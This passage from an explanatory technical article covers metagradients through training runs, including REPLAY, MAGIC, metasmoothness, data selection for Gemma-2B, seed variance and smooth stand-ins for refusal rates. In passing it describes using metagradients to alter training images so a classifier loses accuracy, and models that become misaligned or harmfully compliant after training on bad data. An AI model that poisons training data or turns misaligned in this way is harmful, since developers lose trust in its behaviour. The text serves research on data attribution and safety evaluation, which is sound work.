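f(z) = φ(A(z))

and the metagradient is the list of its slopes with respect to every setting. Training proceeds in steps, sₜ₊₁ = hₜ(sₜ, z), where the state sₜ contains the model's weights and anything else the optimiser keeps track of. The chain rule gives

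∂f/∂z = Σₜ (∂φ/∂sₜ₊₁) · (∂hₜ/∂z)

Each term is the direct effect of the settings on one step, multiplied by the effect of that step's result on the final measurement.

Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each training step moves it a fraction z of the remaining distance to 1. With z = 0.1, the weight is 0.1 after one step and 0.19 after two. Raising z slightly increases the final weight in two ways. The first step grows at a rate of 1, but this leaves less distance for the second step to cover, so the final weight grows at a rate of only 0.9. The second step also covers a larger fraction of the remaining 0.9, which adds another 0.9 to the rate. The metagradient is therefore 1.8. Training again with z = 0.11 gives a final weight of 0.2079, a rise of 0.0179, compared with the 0.018 that the metagradient predicts.

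The calculation works backwards from the last training step, so it needs every intermediate state in reverse order. Storing them all is impractical. Each state takes about 24 gigabytes for a model with 2 billion parameters trained with Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight.

Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed. In a run of 1,000 steps, it could save every hundredth state, restart from state 900 saving every tenth, then restart from state 990 saving them all. It differentiates back through those last ten steps, deletes their states and restarts from state 980. For T steps, with k segments at each level, REPLAY stores about k·logₖ(T) states and takes as many steps as 1 + logₖ(T) training runs. In this example, that is 30 states and four runs. The recomputed states have to match the originals,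 so the seed and data order must stay fixed.

Differentiating through a step also takes longer than performing it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) estimate in *MAGIC* that the whole calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The largest model in either paper is Google's Gemma-2B, with 2 billion parameters. Both teams fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

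A metagradient saves little over finite differences when the mixture has only seven data groups. The shares sum to one, so only six can vary independently, and one-sided finite differences need six runs plus a baseline, not counting repeats. But one experiment with Gemma-2B had 270,679 training examples, and finite differences over individual examples would need 270,680 runs.

### When the exact slope is useless

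When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the slopes were often plus or minus infinity and generally didn't help improve the settings. One cause is that Adam divides by the square root of a running average, v. The slope of √v is 1/(2√v), which is infinite at v = 0, so the team adds a small constant under the root.

The more general problem is that the output can be a jagged function of the settings, and differentiating more accurately would not help. Suppose x + 0.01 sin(40πx) is now the true response to a setting x. At x = 0.025 the exact slope is −0.26, yet raising x by 0.5 raises the output by 0.5.

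Engstrom and colleagues therefore measure how fast the slope changes. They pick a direction v in which to change the settings and a step size h, then train three times, at z, z + hv and z + 2hv. Their measure of metasmoothness is

S = |f(z + 2hv) − 2f(z + hv) + f(z)| / h²

S is the change in slope between the first pair of runs and the second, divided by h, so a smaller S means a smoother response. It estimates the second derivative, which seed noise would normally obscure, but all three runs share a seed.

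A value such as S = 200 is hard to interpret, so in practice the team uses a score between −1 and 1 based on the model's weights. For each weight, the score checks whether the change from the first run to the second has the same sign as the change from the second to the third. It then averages the agreements (+1) and disagreements (−1), counting each weight in proportion to the size of its net change from the first run to the third. If one weight goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and another from 0 to 1 to 0.5, the score is (2 − 0.5)/2.5, or 0.6. One weakness is that a weight that jumps from 0 to 5 and back to 0 doesn't count, because its net change is zero.

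The team used this score to compare training routines for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small pictures. Widening the network, normalising its activity before each non-linear unit instead of after, and scaling down its final output all made training smoother but slightly reduced accuracy. Ilyas and Engstrom found a simpler remedy, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and differentiate only through the rest. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that training is most unstable at the start. But the metagradient then omits the effect of any data the model saw in those first steps.

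A smoothed training routine is a surrogate for the ordinary one, so a developer needs to know whether its slopes also apply to ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues found some evidence that they do. They used metagradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images in ways that would make the classifier less accurate. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78% with the smoothed routine. When they trained an ordinary network on the same images, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a drop about 70% as large.

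### Choosing training data

To choose fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, the team calculated how each example's weight affected the loss on a few sample questions. They then picked a random fifth of the examples, added a copy of those that lowered the loss, removed a copy of those that raised it, and retrained. They repeated this several times for each of two benchmarks, BBH (reasoning) and MMLU (general knowledge). LESS is an earlier method of choosing data.

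| Training data | BBH | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Chosen by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Chosen with metagradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

The gain on BBH could be luck. The test has 920 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The gain on MMLU is more convincing because the test has 18,721 questions and its scores have a standard error below 0.4 points, although a different seed could also change the score.

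The method did better in DataComp-small, a competition to choose training data for a model that matches images with text. Its improvement over the previous record was about as large as that record's improvement over randomly chosen data.

These procedures use only the sign of each slope and retrain after every round. The results show that the signs are right often enough to be useful, but not whether the sizes are right.

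### Checking the predictions against retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom did test the sizes. If gᵢ is the metagradient for the weight of example i, their method, MAGIC, predicts that removing a set of examples changes the output by

−Σ gᵢ

summed over the removed examples. They removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and repeated this with many different subsets. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. Existing methods managed about 0.25 on ResNet-9 and did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. Every prediction starts from the same baseline loss, so this is a test of sensitivity. The predictions were also very close in absolute terms.

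The correlation was lower when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data, because a straight line describes larger changes less well. Random subsets are also an easy case, because the effects of their examples partly cancel. If each of 1,000 examples pushes an output up or down by one unit at random, removing them all typically changes it by about 32 units, compared with 1,000 units if they all push it the same way. Dropping a whole source of data is closer to the second case, so curvature could matter even if the source is only 1% of the data.

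MAGIC needs a separate metagradient for every output it predicts. A safety score averaged over thousands of prompts is one output, but predicting the effect on each of the 3,212 jailbreak prompts used by Chang, Kuo and colleagues would take 3,212 metagradients. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer. One pass through training can differentiate any weighted sum of outputs, so the method computes the slopes of a few well-chosen sums and estimates the individual slopes from those. On ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters, it was more accurate than other methods with the same number of passes.

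*GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC and REPLAY to estimate how each recorded movement sequence in a robot's training data affects the robot's performance on a target task.

### One seed and the average over seeds

MAGIC's high correlations apply to a single seed. For a new run with a different seed, the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

The last term is the noise between seeds, which no method can predict from the data. Fixing the seed sets this term to zero, but the method then estimates how one particular model would have turned out with different data. A developer investigating a released model may want that estimate, but one planning a new run needs the average effect over seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest estimating this by averaging the predictions from several seeds. Each additional seed requires another three to five training runs.

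A metagradient is the limit of a same-seed comparison as the gap between the settings shrinks to zero. Chang, Kuo and colleagues found that rounding differences alone made same-seed pretraining runs differ almost as much as runs with different seeds. Metagradients through a whole pretraining run could therefore be enormous but only weakly related to the average effect. Post-training looks more promising because rounding changed the safety score by less than 1 point there. The success with Gemma-2B also came from fine-tuning an existing model.

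Averaging slopes over seeds fails completely if the output jumps. Suppose again that every run jumps from 0% to 100% misaligned answers, at a share of bad data that varies between seeds around 35%. Each run has a slope of zero on both sides of its jump, so the average slope is zero however many seeds the developer uses. Yet near 35%, the average rate of misaligned answers rises by 15 points for each extra percentage point of bad data. The developer needs runs at different shares of bad data to measure that rise.

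Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, use slopes to predict the distribution of outcomes over seeds. To forecast the results of retraining, they train a model with each of several seeds, differentiate through each run, and shift each model's output by its own predicted change. For a small network trained on data about concrete, the shifted outputs were closer than the original ones to the retrained models' outputs, in both their average and their overall distribution.

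They also found training examples that hardly affect the average but greatly affect the spread. Removing one such example from a small regression problem made the model's predictions vary much more between seeds. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, retraining confirmed several predicted effects of this kind.

An effect on the spread between seeds could matter for safety, but a method that predicts only the average would not detect it. Suppose removing some data leaves a model's average rate of harmful compliance at 10% but raises the standard deviation between seeds from 1 percentage point to 3. If the rates are normally distributed, the chance that a run exceeds 14% rises from about 0.003% to 9%.

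*LoRIF* (2026) describes a test of approximate influence scores against retraining on GPT2-small, a small language model. The test removes 50 training examples one at a time and averages both the predicted and the measured effects over seeds. Within each seed, the runs with and without an example share their initial weights and data order.

### Smooth stand-ins for a refusal rate

REPLAY also requires a measurement that changes smoothly with the model's weights. A refusal rate does not change smoothly, because it comes from counting refusals. With the random numbers fixed, a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every answer the same, so the slope of the count is zero.

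Two simple stand-ins are the model's loss on a fixed set of refusals and the log-likelihood of a refusal minus that of a harmful answer to the same prompt. Both are smooth, but they cover only answers written in advance. They can also miss real differences, as a similar score did for the misaligned model trained on bad financial advice.

Another option uses the model's own answers. Sample n answers from the trained model, hold them fixed, and define

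φ = (1/n) Σ Jᵢ log p(yᵢ)

where Jᵢ is 1 if the judge calls answer yᵢ a refusal and 0 otherwise, and p(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gives that answer. The value of φ is not the refusal rate. But at the model's current weights, its slope equals the slope of the true refusal probability, on average over the sampled answers. Reinforcement learning relies on the same identity.

If a model has only two possible answers and refuses 80% of the time, about 80% of the samples are refusals. The log-probability of refusing rises by 0.2 per unit of log-odds, so φ has a slope of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The refusal probability p has the same slope, p(1 − p) = 0.16. The stand-in φ therefore matches the slope of p but not its value, just as the surrogate x + 0.5 does for y = x.

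The slope of φ is noisy when n is small, but sampling more answers takes little compute compared with training. The judge's errors carry over into φ, as they do into any refusal rate. The identity holds only at the current weights, so the prediction gets worse as the change in training data grows.

Choosing data with any of these stand-ins also risks overfitting to the examples used to measure it. When Engstrom and colleagues chose data for Gemma-2B, they minimised the loss on only 57 sample questions for MMLU and 23 for BBH. Over successive rounds, the gap between the loss on these questions and on others widened, and signs of overfitting appeared. A developer who chose data to raise φ on a few dozen harmful prompts might get a model that refuses those prompts but few other harmful ones.

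The developer can check by retraining on the old and new data and measuring the actual refusal rates on different prompts. If seed noise is as large as Chang, Kuo and colleagues found, the developer would need nine post-training runs on each dataset, all from the same base model, to get a standard error of about 1 point.
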